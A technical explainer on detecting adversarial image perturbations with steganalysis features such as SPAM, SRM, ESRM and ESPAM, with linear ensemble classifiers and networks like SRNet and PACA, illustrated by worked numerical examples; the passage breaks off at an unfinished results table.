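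The other predictors are nonlinear and take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals at each pixel. In Liu and colleagues' example, two of these residuals are found by subtracting the current pixel from the pixel to its right and from the pixel below it. Suppose the current pixel lies just left of a vertical edge, so that these residuals are 60 and 1. The maximum, 60, reflects only the edge, but the minimum, 1, measures how closely the pixel matches the one below it. If the edge went from bright to dark, the residuals might be −60 and 1, and the maximum would be the useful one. Keeping both the minimum and the maximum gives the detector some information about small changes next to edges.

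SRM then makes the residuals coarser. It divides each one by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number and replaces anything beyond ±2 with ±2:

$$r = \mathrm{trunc}_2\left(\mathrm{round}\left(R/q\right)\right)$$

This leaves five possible values, from −2 to 2. SPAM leaves out differences that are too large, whereas SRM counts them as the nearest value in its range. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which uses the same steps to detect forged images, explains that residuals need this treatment because they can take too many values to count easily. Four neighbouring simple differences have 511⁴ (about 68 billion) possible combinations, but only 5⁴ = 625 if each is limited to values from −2 to 2.

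Finally, SRM counts those combinations in a co-occurrence matrix, which has one cell for each of the 625. It adds one to a cell whenever four consecutive residuals along a row or column match that cell's combination. Matches count equally wherever they occur in the image, unless the analyst weights each one by how likely an attack is to change that spot. Unlike SPAM's transition probabilities, these are counts of whole patterns.

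The row of eight pixels from the SPAM example can go through the same steps. With the weights 1, −2 and 1, a step size of 2 and halves rounded away from zero, the six pixels that have neighbours on both sides give these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Residuals | 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1, 3, −4, 1, 1 |
| Quantised | 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 1 | 0, −1, 2, −2, 1, 1 |
| Runs of four | (0, −1, 1, 0) | (0, −1, 2, −2) |
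| | (−1, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 2, −2, 1) |
| | (1, 0, −1, 1) | (2, −2, 1, 1) |

All three runs have moved to other cells, each with 2 next to −2. One of the two adjacent pixels is therefore brighter than its neighbours predict and the other is darker, which is the kind of pattern an isolated change leaves.

### How the counts reach 34,671

Many of the 625 cells describe patterns that should be about equally common in natural images. If mirroring a picture doesn't change its statistics, (0, −1, 2, −2) should occur about as often as (−2, 2, −1, 0). If turning it into a photographic negative doesn't change them either, both should be about as common as (0, 1, −2, 2) and (2, −2, 1, 0). Symmetrisation adds the counts of such cells together, which reduces the number of features and gives each remaining feature more observations.

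For a linear predictor, symmetrisation reduces 625 cells to 169. It merges most cells in groups of four, but patterns that equal their own mirror image, or its negative, form smaller groups. Reversing every sign turns a minimum into a maximum, so a pattern of minimum residuals is merged with the reversed-sign pattern of maximum residuals. Together, the minimum and maximum matrices give 325 features.

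DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a page of code from Fridrich's research group at Binghamton University, lists 34,671 features in 106 submodels for SRM. The SRMQ1 version, which uses one step size for each predictor, has 12,753 features. A linear submodel contains two matrices of 169 features, for a total of 338. *An In-Depth Study on Open-Set Camera Model Identification* (2019) uses a feature vector of the same length to recognise which model of camera took a picture.

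| Kind of residual | Submodels per step size | Features in each | Step sizes | Total features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple differences, linear | 1 | 338 | 2 | 676 |
| Simple differences, min/max | 10 | 325 | 2 | 6,500 |
| Longer filters, linear | 5 | 338 | 3 | 5,070 |
| Longer filters, min/max | 23 | 325 | 3 | 22,425 |
| All | 39 | | | 34,671 |

Multiplying the number of submodels by the number of step sizes gives 2 + 20 + 15 + 69 = 106. With one step size each, the 39 submodels have 12,753 features. They include 45 predictors, since the six linear submodels contain two each and the other 33 submodels count as one each.

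The step sizes are q = c, 1.5c and 2c, where c is the multiplier in the residual formula. For simple differences, c is 1 and the residuals are whole numbers. Steps of 1.5 and 2 then both turn 1 and 2 into 1, and anything from 3 upwards into 2, so a third step size would only duplicate features.

Dividing a residual by c gives the prediction error in grey levels. Even at the largest step size, q = 2c, every error of 3 or more falls in the same bin, so SRM cannot distinguish an error of 3 from one of 30. This makes sense for hidden messages, which usually change pixels by one level. For a strong attack, SRM measures how many pixels fit badly with their neighbours and how these pixels are arranged, but not how badly they fit.

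### Adding colour

SRM works on a single channel, so for colour photographs Bonnet and colleagues calculated it from the luminance, a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values that represents brightness. But changes in different colours can cancel in that sum. With the common weights of 0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue, raising red by 2 and lowering green by 1 changes the luminance by about 0.01, which disappears when the result is rounded.

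SCRMQ1, the colour version, has 18,157 features. It calculates the 12,753 features of SRMQ1 on the red, green and blue channels separately. The three channels must share the same cells, because the number of features doesn't triple. The other 5,404 features compare the channels. To calculate them, SCRMQ1 takes the red, green and blue residuals at each pixel, truncates them to the range −3 to 3, and counts how often each combination occurs.

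Comparing channels is useful because most cameras measure only one colour at each pixel and fill in the other two from nearby pixels. Goljan, Fridrich and Cogranne (2014), in *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images*, report that the added features are extremely powerful when an image still shows traces of this process. The features were especially effective against steganographic programs that choose where to make changes based on the image's content, because these programs tend to change the same pixels in all three channels. An attack on a classifier could also disturb the relations between colours, though shrinking and compressing a photograph may already have weakened them.

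Even this set leaves out useful information about hidden messages. Abdulrahman and colleagues added 4,406 features that describe the strength of edges and how the image varies along them. This reduced the error rate with equal priors from 19.5% to 15.6% for messages hidden by a program called S-UNIWARD at 0.3 bits per colour value.

### Why small images are harder

All of these features are estimated by counting, so they are more precise for larger images. A row of 32 pixels contains 31 differences and 29 runs of three consecutive differences. A 32-by-32 image, as in CIFAR-10, therefore has 32 × 29 = 928 horizontal runs to fill SPAM's 343 cells. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 221 = 49,504 horizontal runs.

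| Image | Horizontal runs | Runs per SPAM cell | Runs per SRM cell before symmetrisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 928 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 224 × 224 | 49,504 | 144 | 79 |

(The number of runs is the same for SRM because it extends the image by mirroring it at the borders. That gives 32 residuals in a row of 32 pixels, and 29 runs of four.)

If the runs were independent, the count in a cell expected to contain 2.7 of them, as in the small image, would typically be off by about 1.6, or 61%. In the large image, where a cell is expected to contain 144, the count would be off by 12, or 8%. An attack that reduced a cell's share of the runs by a fifth would therefore be hidden by random variation in the small image but would stand out in the large one. Many cells contain fewer runs than these averages, because the runs in a photograph concentrate in the cells for small differences. The columns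 provide new runs but reading a row backwards does not, so averaging over directions helps less than the number of directions suggests.

For a small grey image of 1,024 pixels, SRM computes 34,671 features, or about 34 per pixel. Many of these features must be nearly empty or closely related to one another. Detection is still possible because a classifier can combine weak evidence from many cells and a strong attack changes a large share of the runs, but a subtle attack on an image this small produces little measurable change.

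Bonnet and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with pointing out that steganalysis works better on larger images. But more pixels also let an attacker produce the same shift in the output with a smaller change to each one, by the rule that Goodfellow and colleagues gave for linear models. The detector's advantage on large images is therefore greatest against attacks with a fixed epsilon, which don't reduce the change per pixel as the image grows, and smaller against attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works.

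### What else changes the residuals

Residuals also carry information about how someone made or edited a picture, and researchers in image forensics have used SRM's filters for other tasks. *A Noise and Edge extraction-based dual-branch method for Shallowfake and Deepfake Localization* (2024) uses them to help find the manipulated parts of an image. It describes SRM as starting from 30 basic filters, fewer than 45 because this count leaves out the minimum and maximum combinations. Other detectors use networks that learn their filters from examples.

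This versatility creates a risk for experiments on adversarial images. If a few hundred of these features can help to identify a camera's model, a classifier trained on thousands of them can easily learn differences between two sets of images that have nothing to do with an attack. DDE Lab warns of a similar problem with its features for JPEG images, because two versions of one extractor calculate a step of JPEG compression differently. If an analyst used one version for the cover images and the other for the stego images, the detector would partly be detecting the change of software, and its error rate would be misleadingly low.

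The same could happen if a researcher takes clean photographs directly from their JPEG files but resizes the attacked ones to fit the classifier, or rounds the pixel values of only one group. A detector could then separate the groups perfectly without responding to the perturbation. To avoid this, the researcher has to put the clean images through the same resizing, rounding and saving as the attacked ones.

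## Weighting the features by where an attack would change the image

SPAM and SRM give every run of differences or residuals the same weight, wherever it occurs in the image. If an attack changes only part of the image, the unchanged runs add random variation but no evidence of the attack. An analyst who can guess where the changes probably are can give the runs there more weight.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A clean image contains 50,000 runs, and 2% of them fall in a certain cell. An attack changes one tenth of the image, and within that tenth it raises the cell's share to 2.6%. If the runs are independent, the analyst gets these results:

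| Runs counted | Expected count in a clean image | Typical random variation | Increase due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 30 |
| The 5,000 in the attacked tenth | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| 5,000, half of them in the attacked tenth | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 100 | 10 | 3 |

Across the whole image, the attack's effect is no larger than the random variation, but within the tenth of the image that was attacked, it is three times as large as that variation. A guess about which part was attacked helps even if it is only half right, but a guess unrelated to the attack is worse than counting the whole image.

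### Embedding probabilities in steganalysis

Steganographic programs are more likely to change pixels in complex parts of a picture. Steganalysts call the probabilities of changing each pixel the selection channel. According to *Steganalysis Features for Content-Adaptive JPEG Steganography*, these probabilities depend on the size of the message and the complexity of the content. An analyst who knows the program and can guess the size of the message can therefore calculate the probabilities.

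Calculating the embedding probabilities exactly requires the cover image, which the analyst doesn't have, but the stego image gives a rough estimate. S-UNIWARD's probabilities contained an artefact that its designers had suspected might be a weakness, although tests with rich models had not revealed one. *Further study on the security of S-UNIWARD* (Denemark, Fridrich and Holub, 2014) used the estimated probabilities to build new features that could detect S-UNIWARD's changes. DDE Lab lists only 1,183 features in this set. Adjusting one constant in S-UNIWARD was enough to prevent the attack.

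Those features targeted a single program. *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images* (Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues, 2014) built the same kind of knowledge into SRM. The researchers remark that it seems obvious from signal detection theory that the probabilities should help, but less clear how to put them into features for a trained classifier. Their version has the same 34,671 features as SRM but changes how much each group of residuals adds to its cell. In tests on three steganographic programs, even imprecise probabilities made detection substantially more accurate. Programs that concentrated their changes too heavily seemed more vulnerable than those that spread them out.

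Weighting also seems to help more when the hidden message is short. In its review of earlier methods, *Green Steganalyzer* (2023) describes a similar weighting scheme as especially effective below 0.20 bits per pixel, compared with other methods that use hand-designed features. If the same holds for attacks on classifiers, weighting should help most against attacks that change few pixels, and least against FGSM, which changes nearly all of them.

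### Estimating the map

The defender has the classifier, so they can find out where an attack would change the image by starting one, rather than by recalculating embedding costs, which an attack on a classifier doesn't have. Liu and colleagues first tried this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Based on Steganalysis* (2018) and published a revised method in 2019 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The result is a modification probability map, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. They compute the map in one of three ways, depending on the attack.

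For FGSM and IGSM, the defender picks L classes at random and computes the gradient of the loss with each class as the target. The defender then takes the absolute values of each gradient, rescales them so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and averages the L results:

$$P_{i,j} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{p=1}^{L} \frac{|g^{(p)}_{i,j}| - \min|g^{(p)}|}{\max|g^{(p)}| - \min|g^{(p)}|}$$

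Here g⁽ᵖ⁾ is the gradient for the p-th target class, and Liu and colleagues set L to 100. Suppose an image has four pixels, with gradient magnitudes of 2, 4, 10 and 3 for one target and 1, 5, 4 and 9 for another. Rescaling gives 0, 0.25, 1 and 0.125 for the first target, and 0, 0.5, 0.375 and 1 for the second. With L = 2, the map is the average of these, which is 0, 0.375, 0.69 and 0.56.

For Carlini-Wagner, the defender runs L complete targeted attacks on the received image, subtracts that image from each result, then rescales and averages the absolute differences in the same way. DeepFool cannot target a chosen class, so the defender runs it once and rescales the single difference.

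These numbers are only loosely probabilities. Rescaling removes the overall size of the perturbation, so the map doesn't show whether an attacker would change many pixels or few. A single extreme value also sets the scale for the whole image. If the largest gradient is 50 times the typical one, a typical pixel gets a value of about 0.02 at most.

The name fits FGSM even less well. FGSM moves pixels by the full epsilon however small the gradient is, so the true probability of a change is close to 1 almost everywhere. The size of the gradient instead measures how strongly the classifier responds to that pixel. This size is more informative for IGSM, which recomputes the gradient after each step. A pixel with a strong gradient will tend to keep moving in one direction, while a weak gradient may change sign and move the pixel back.

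Even so, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved detection of FGSM as well as the other attacks. They compared detectors with and without the map, which shows that the map helps but not why. Finding the changed pixels can hardly explain the improvement for FGSM. The map may instead give more weight to parts of the image where residuals are easier to interpret. Or the map itself may differ between clean and attacked images, which would give the detector information about the classifier's reaction as well as about the pixels. Weighting the features with a map from an unrelated image, or with a simple measure of texture, would help separate these explanations.

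### ESRM: the largest of four probabilities

ESRM, the enhanced version of SRM, follows the 2014 rule of Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues. SRM adds 1 to a cell whenever four consecutive residuals match its pattern. ESRM instead adds the largest of the four modification probabilities:

$$C_{d_0d_1d_2d_3} = \sum_{i,j}\; \max_{k=0,\dots,3} P_{i,j+k}\,\left[\,r_{i,j+k} = d_k \text{ for all } k\,\right]$$

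Here r is the quantised residual, d₀ to d₃ are the four values that define the cell, and the square bracket is 1 if the pattern matches and 0 otherwise. (Liu and colleagues print r with the subscript i,j instead of i,j+k, which would require one residual to equal all four values. This must be a slip.)

Suppose the four pixels have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. SRM would add 1 to the cell, and ESRM would add 0.8. If the third pixel's probability were also 0.1, ESRM would add only 0.2.

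The maximum is a sensible choice because changing one pixel can be enough to move the whole group to another cell. The weight should therefore reflect the chance that at least one of the four pixels changed. If the changes are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.87, so the maximum of 0.8 is a fair approximation. The maximum is less accurate when several pixels have similar probabilities. With four values of 0.5, the chance of at least one change is 0.94, but ESRM adds only 0.5.

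The rule also doesn't account for changes to pixels outside the group, although a residual depends on a pixel's neighbours as well as on the pixel itself. Take the filter with weights 1, −2 and 1, and suppose the central pixel never changes but its right-hand neighbour changes by one grey level nine times in ten. The residual then changes nine times in ten, but the rule assigns it a probability of 0. Denemark, Fridrich and Comesaña-Alfaro (2016), in *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features*, identified this problem and proposed adding up the expected size of the change in the residual instead, which improved the detection of four steganographic programs. ESRM still uses the older rule.

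### ESPAM: a formula that needs interpreting

ESPAM, the enhanced version of SPAM, keeps the 686 features and multiplies by the probabilities of all four pixels in a run. For the left-to-right direction, Liu and colleagues' formula is, in compact notation:

$$M'_{x,y,z} = M_{x,y,z}\,\prod_{k=0}^{3} P_{i,j+k}$$

The symbol ∏ means that the four probabilities are multiplied together. Nobody could compute this formula exactly as printed. M is a transition probability estimated from the whole image, so it has one value for each combination of x, y and z. But the four values of P belong to particular pixels, and the formula doesn't specify which of the thousands of runs in the image they should come from.

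The sensible interpretation is that each observed transition is weighted by the product of its four probabilities before the transitions are added up. This interpretation leaves open whether to divide the weighted total for a transition by the number of runs that begin with the same two differences or by the total weight of those runs. Dividing by the number of runs is closer to the printed formula, because it gives exactly M multiplied by the average weight of the runs where the transition occurs.

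Suppose an image has ten places where two differences of 0 occur in a row. Eight are in a patch of sky, where the next difference is 0 and each run has a weight of 0.01. The other two are near an object's outline, where the next difference is 2 and each run has a weight of 0.3.

| Next difference | SPAM | Weighted total divided by number of runs | Weighted total divided by total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
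| 0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

In both versions, the runs near the outline contribute most to the features. In the first, the features also depend on how large the map's values are, so any difference between the maps of clean and attacked images would directly affect the features. The same is true of ESRM's counts.

Low probabilities reduce the weight much more when the probabilities are multiplied than when the maximum is taken. For the earlier values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.0016, which is the chance that all four pixels changed if the changes are independent. A run with four values of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.0625, about 39 times as much, although the chance that it contains at least one change is only slightly higher. ESPAM therefore gives more weight to places where an attack would change whole groups of neighbouring pixels, and little to an isolated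 change.

The 2018 version used milder weighting. It added 1 to the averaged gradients, so each pixel's weight lay between 1 and 2 and a run's weight between 1 and 16. The example run would have had a weight of about 2.6, and a run in the least sensitive part of the picture would still have counted in full.

### What the defender needs, and what it costs

The defender needs access to the classifier's internals to compute a gradient. Defenders protecting their own network have this access, but they cannot add the detector to a classifier that someone else runs and that returns only labels.

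The amount of computation depends heavily on the attack. FGSM requires 100 gradients per image, whereas classifying the image takes one forward pass. Carlini-Wagner requires 100 complete attacks per image. If one attack took 1,000 gradient steps, examining a single image would take 100,000 gradients. Liu and colleagues' experiments used 40,000 clean images and an attacked version of each, so computing a separate map for every image would take 8 million Carlini-Wagner attacks, but only 80,000 DeepFool attacks.

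Liu and colleagues say that SRM and ESRM take much longer to compute than the smaller feature sets because they have so many features. They present ESPAM as a way to get results comparable to SRM's on FGSM and IGSM with far fewer features. But ESPAM needs the same map as ESRM. Against Carlini-Wagner, the 100 attacks could easily take longer than computing SRM's 34,671 features, so ESPAM may well be slower than plain SRM despite having fewer features.

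The defender must also know which attack to imitate. Running a separate detector for each common attack would mean computing several maps for every image, and most of that computation would go to the Carlini-Wagner map.

Even a defender who knows the attack may misjudge which pixels it changed if the attacker used a different network. An image made to fool that network may fool the defender's too, but the attacker changes the pixels that matter to their own network, and the defender's map may highlight different ones. The less the two networks have in common, the closer the defender's case is to the last row of the first table, where the guess makes detection worse.

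### When the image is already adversarial

The defender computes the map from the image they receive, which may already be adversarial. Steganalysts have a milder form of this problem, because embedding costs depend on the image's local content, which a hidden message barely alters. The problem is worse for the defender because a classifier's gradients depend on how it responds to the image, and an attack is designed to change that response.

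For FGSM and IGSM, the usual loss function gives some idea of what should happen. Before a classifier converts its scores into probabilities, it has one score z for each class. If it is confident that an image shows a cat, the gradient for a target class t is approximately

$$\nabla J \approx \nabla z_{cat} - \nabla z_t$$

The gradient of the cat score is therefore present in nearly all of the 100 gradients. Once an attack has made the classifier confident that the picture shows a dog, the gradient of the dog score takes its place. The two maps will be alike only if the classifier relies on mostly the same pixels for both answers. This is plausible, since either answer would depend more on the animal than on the background, but it is not guaranteed. An attack that stops at the boundary between the classes should alter the map less, because the classifier gives both answers similar probabilities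 there, so both gradients contribute.

DeepFool should be the most stable case. When an image has just crossed a boundary, that boundary is usually still the nearest one, and the shortest way back is along the same line. The return step has the opposite sign and a different length, but taking absolute values and rescaling remove these differences. If the boundary were flat, the two maps would be identical.

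Liu and colleagues report that the maps of a normal image and its adversarial version were "quite similar" in their experiments, but illustrate this with only one pair of images. The correlation between the two maps across a few thousand images, separately for each attack, would be much more informative.

The maps don't have to match for the detector to work on an attack it has been trained on. A systematic difference between them could even help, as long as the same difference appears in training and in use. But the researcher has to compute each attacked image's map from the attacked image itself. With Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, reusing the difference between the attacked image and its clean original would be a serious mistake. That difference is the perturbation, so it would give the detector the location of every change, which no defender could know in practice.

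## Classifiers: linear ensembles and networks built for weak signals

SPAM reduces an image to 686 numbers and SRM reduces it to 34,671, which a detector must then combine into one score. Liu and colleagues used many small linear classifiers that vote. Bonnet and colleagues used a single linear classifier and compared it with SRNet, a neural network that learns its own statistics from the pixels.

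### The Fisher linear discriminant

A Fisher linear discriminant (FLD) is a linear classifier that scores each image with a weighted sum of its features. Its weights put the average scores of clean and adversarial images as far apart as possible relative to the spread within each group.

Let μ₀ be the average feature vector x of the clean training images and μ₁ that of the adversarial ones. The within-class scatter matrix measures how much the features vary, separately and together, around the average of their own group:

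$$S_W = \sum_{clean}(x-\mu_0)(x-\mu_0)^T + \sum_{adv}(x-\mu_1)(x-\mu_1)^T$$

For a list of weights w, the average scores of the two groups differ by wᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀), and the spread of scores within the groups is wᵀS_W w. Fisher's criterion is the squared difference divided by the spread:

$$J(w) = \frac{\left[w^T(\mu_1-\mu_0)\right]^2}{w^T S_W\, w}$$

Setting the derivative to zero shows that S_W w must be proportional to μ₁ − μ₀. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, so the solution is

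$$w = S_W^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The simplest threshold is the midpoint between the two average scores. Liu and colleagues' program instead minimises the total error under equal priors.

Here is an invented example with two features. Feature a is the percentage of an image's runs that fall in a cell for large residuals. Feature b is the percentage in a cell that fills up in textured images but that the attack doesn't affect. The attack raises a by 3 points in each of four images:

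| Image | a, clean | a, attacked | b, both | a − b, clean | a − b, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

No threshold on a alone gets more than six of the eight versions right, because a textured clean image has more large residuals than a smooth attacked one. Feature b alone is useless, since it is the same before and after the attack. The formula gives

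$$S_W = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 32 \\ 32 & 32 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mu_1-\mu_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.375 \\ -0.375 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is therefore proportional to a − b. Subtracting b removes the part of a that is due to texture. The average score is 0 for the clean images and 3 for the attacked ones, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the two groups perfectly.

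This is also a reason to be careful when discarding features. *Green Steganalyzer* describes an earlier scheme that examined features both singly and in groups, then used Fisher's criterion to keep those that best separate cover and stego images. Feature b would score zero if examined singly, and would be discarded.

### Too many features for one discriminant

Steganalysts came to use tens of thousands of features partly because steganographers had begun designing programs to preserve the statistics that analysts already measured. The slides for *Steganalysis in high dimensions* give the example of HUGO, which minimises the distortion it causes in a feature space of ten million dimensions.

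With 34,671 features, S_W has about 1.2 billion entries, which take up 9.6 gigabytes at eight bytes each. A large computer can store that, but estimating it well is harder. Liu and colleagues trained on 25,000 clean images and their attacked versions, which gave them 50,000 feature vectors, or about 1.4 per feature. Bonnet and colleagues had 15,651 pairs, or 31,302 vectors, which is fewer than the number of SRM features, so S_W has no inverse. With so few vectors, some set of weights will also almost always separate the training images perfectly, even with random labels.

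A rough calculation shows that 50,000 vectors are not enough either. Suppose the features follow normal distributions and the best possible weights would misclassify 2.3% of images. Standard results on large random matrices then imply that weights estimated from 50,000 independent vectors would misclassify about 15% of new images, but almost none of the training images. Real features are not normally distributed, and the training vectors come in related pairs, so 15% is only a rough estimate. But a plain discriminant trained on all the SRM features would still fit a lot of noise.

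### Random subsets, voting and out-of-bag error

Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub (2012), in *Ensemble Classifiers for Steganalysis of Digital Media*, avoided this by training many discriminants, each on a random subset of the features. Typical settings in *Steganalysis in high dimensions* are 30 to 150 discriminants with 300 to 3,000 features each.

In an ensemble of 100 discriminants with 2,000 features each, every scatter matrix has 4 million entries, and Liu and colleagues' training set would provide 25 vectors per feature. Training all 100 takes roughly a fifth of the arithmetic needed to train one discriminant on all 34,671 features.

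Each discriminant labels the image clean or adversarial, and the ensemble uses the majority label. If 101 discriminants were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 2 images in 100,000. Real discriminants are much less independent, because they train on largely the same pictures and an attack that hardly changes an image will defeat most of them at once. The feature subsets are random so that the discriminants use different features, which makes their mistakes less alike.

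The drawback is that features which work well together rarely end up in the same subset. With these settings, the chance that a and b from the example ever share a discriminant is only about 28%. The method works anyway because SRM's features are highly redundant. A discriminant that has a but not b will probably have some other feature that responds to texture.

Each discriminant also trains on a different bootstrap sample. To make one from 25,000 pairs, the program draws 25,000 times at random with replacement, so about 37% of the pairs are never drawn. About 37 of the 100 discriminants have therefore not trained on a given image, and only those discriminants vote on it. The out-of-bag error is the share of training images that these votes misclassify.

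Liu and colleagues used the out-of-bag error to set the subset size and the number of discriminants, and they describe it as an unbiased estimate of the error on unseen data. This is fair for new images from the same collection with the same attack, although choosing the settings with the lowest error makes the estimate slightly optimistic. The out-of-bag error does not measure performance on attacks that are missing from the training set.

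The usual alternative in 2012 was the support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. A Gaussian SVM can draw curved boundaries, but it compares training vectors with one another, and 50,000 vectors form about 1.25 billion pairs. According to Binghamton University's page for the ensemble program, the ensemble's main advantage is speed, and it is about as accurate as a linear SVM or slightly better, but may be slightly less accurate than a Gaussian SVM when the best boundary is complicated.

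### One regularised classifier instead of a vote

Cogranne, Sedighi and colleagues (2015) found in *Is Ensemble Classifier Needed for Steganalysis in High-Dimensional Feature Spaces?* that linear classifiers performed just as well as the ensemble on a wide range of steganographic programs and feature sets. Steganalysts had generally assumed that a single linear classifier could not match the ensemble's boundary, which voting made non-linear. Averaging the discriminants' scores before applying a threshold would make the ensemble exactly linear, because an average of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Voting turns each score into a yes or no first, which allows the boundary to bend.

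Their classifiers are regularised versions of the FLD. One common form of regularisation adds a constant λ to the diagonal of the scatter matrix:

$$w = (S_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

Here, I is the identity matrix. With few training images, some combinations of features hardly vary within either group by chance, and the plain discriminant relies on them too heavily. The constant λ sets a minimum spread for every combination. In the two-feature example, λ = 8 changes the score from a − b to a − 0.8b, which still separates all eight versions. As λ grows very large, the score approaches a alone, which makes two mistakes. The analyst therefore has to choose λ by testing several values on images kept out of training.

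Cogranne and colleagues also report that modern solvers train such a classifier with much less computation than the ensemble. An iterative solver repeatedly multiplies the table of training features by trial weights and adjusts the weights, so it never has to build S_W. With 50,000 vectors of 34,671 features, one step takes about 3.5 billion multiplications. A hundred steps would take 350 billion, compared with about 20 trillion for the ensemble of 100 discriminants.

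Bonnet and colleagues used this kind of classifier with both SRM and its colour version, SCRMQ1. They could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' good results with SRM, and suggested that subtler attacks or the rounding of pixel values might be responsible. Cogranne and colleagues' finding makes the change of classifier a less likely explanation, though they tested on hidden messages rather than attacks.

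### Networks that keep the fine detail

A convolutional neural network slides small filters over an image, then more filters over the resulting maps. It learns the filters and the final classifier together, so nobody has to design the statistics by hand. Chaumont (2019) reports in *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* that a network first came close to rich models with an ensemble in 2015, and that later networks did better.

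Networks designed to recognise objects are poorly suited to this task, mainly because of pooling, which replaces a small block of values with their average or maximum. ResNet-34, a common image classifier, halves the width and height of its input twice before its main layers. This saves memory and helps it recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. But average pooling is also a low-pass filter, as Chaumont points out, so it removes the fine variation that steganalysts measure.

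An attack might turn a flat row of 100s into 108, 92, 108, 92. Averaging neighbouring pairs gives 100 and 100, which removes the perturbation. If the network first applies a filter with weights 1, −2 and 1, the residuals alternate between 32 and −32 and average to zero. If it takes their absolute values before averaging, the result is 32. A network for weak signals therefore has to filter at full resolution, apply a non-linear step such as the absolute value, and only then pool. SRM similarly sorts residuals into cells at full resolution, then counts them over the whole image.

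*Yedrouj-Net* (2018) is still close to SRM. It begins with 30 fixed high-pass filters taken from SRM, applies absolute values and truncation, and does no pooling in its first block of layers.

Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich (2019), who designed SRNet, wanted to remove such hand-made parts. In *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images*, they describe an enlarged front section that computes noise residuals with filters the network learns for itself, with pooling switched off so that it doesn't suppress the hidden signal. *STD-NET* (2022) sets out the layers for an image of 256 by 256 pixels:

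| Layers | What they do | Size of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Convolutions without pooling | 256 × 256 |
| 3 to 7 | Five blocks with shortcut connections, without pooling | 256 × 256 |
| 8 to 12 | Gradual shrinking, with more maps at each stage | down to 16 × 16 |

In SRNet, the number of maps, or channels, grows from 16 to 512 in layers 8 to 12. In the unpooled layers, 16 full-size maps hold about 1 million values, whereas the 512 small maps at the end hold about 131,000. SRNet thus has many values to represent fine, high-frequency detail before it reduces resolution.

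A shortcut connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn what to add. (Blocks with shortcuts are called residual blocks, which explains the paper's title, but they are unrelated to the residuals of pixel prediction.) If each of five ordinary blocks preserved 80% of a weak signal, about a third would remain after the fifth. With shortcuts, the signal can pass through all five unchanged.

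Later work supports the view that SRNet's unpooled bottom section matters most. *STD-NET* describes the middle and top sections as largely following computer vision designs and quite redundant. In an earlier project, the same researchers had drastically shrunk those sections with comparable performance, but could not do the same to the bottom section.

Boroumand and colleagues further improved SRNet's detection of hidden messages by adding a second input, the selection channel, which maps the probability of an embedding change at each location. A defender could presumably supply a modification probability map in the same way.

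### Two hybrids

Gao and colleagues (2021) combined the two approaches. Their network has one stream for the image and another for its SRM residuals. It joins them by bilinear pooling, which multiplies every output of one stream by every output of the other at each position in the image, then averages the products over all positions.

An invented example shows why averaging the products of the two streams' outputs is better than combining their separate averages. Suppose one stream outputs 1 where the image is smooth and 0 where it is textured, and the other outputs 1 where the residual is large and 0 where it is small. A clean image has a smooth half with small residuals and a textured half with large ones. In the attacked image, the large residuals are in the smooth half and the small ones are in the textured half. Each stream's average is 0.5 for both images, so the separate averages do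 not distinguish them. The average of the products is 0 for the clean image and 0.5 for the attacked one. Schöttle and colleagues' detector similarly gives more weight to residuals in flat areas, but the bilinear network can learn which combinations matter.

In *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space*, Chen and colleagues proposed PACA (short for "pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts"), a detector that combines an image stream with a stream that measures how the protected classifier responds. They noticed that attacks that change an image very little, such as DDN, usually produce a wrong answer with low confidence, because they stop just past the decision boundary. PGD goes much further past the boundary, so the classifier's confidence is high, but the larger perturbation is easier to detect in the pixels.

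To use this, the defender runs the image through the classifier, treats the predicted label as correct and computes the loss, which is small if the classifier is confident. The defender then calculates the gradient of that loss for every pixel and passes its absolute value to the second stream. When only two classes are plausible and the predicted one has probability p, the gradient is

$$\nabla L = (1-p)\,(\nabla z_{second} - \nabla z_{top})$$

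As before, z is the classifier's score for a class. The factor 1 − p is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.45 at 55%, so the whole gradient is larger when the classifier is less confident. The rescaling in Liu and colleagues' modification probability map discards this information.

The two streams share a design that borrows from steganalysis networks. It avoids average pooling in the front layers and uses shortcuts to preserve the weak signal. Each stream ends by using the covariances between its channels rather than only their averages, which resembles bilinear pooling of a stream with itself. PACA adds the two streams' scores to get its final answer.

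Chen and colleagues removed or replaced parts of PACA to see what each contributed. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in matched tests:

| Version | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
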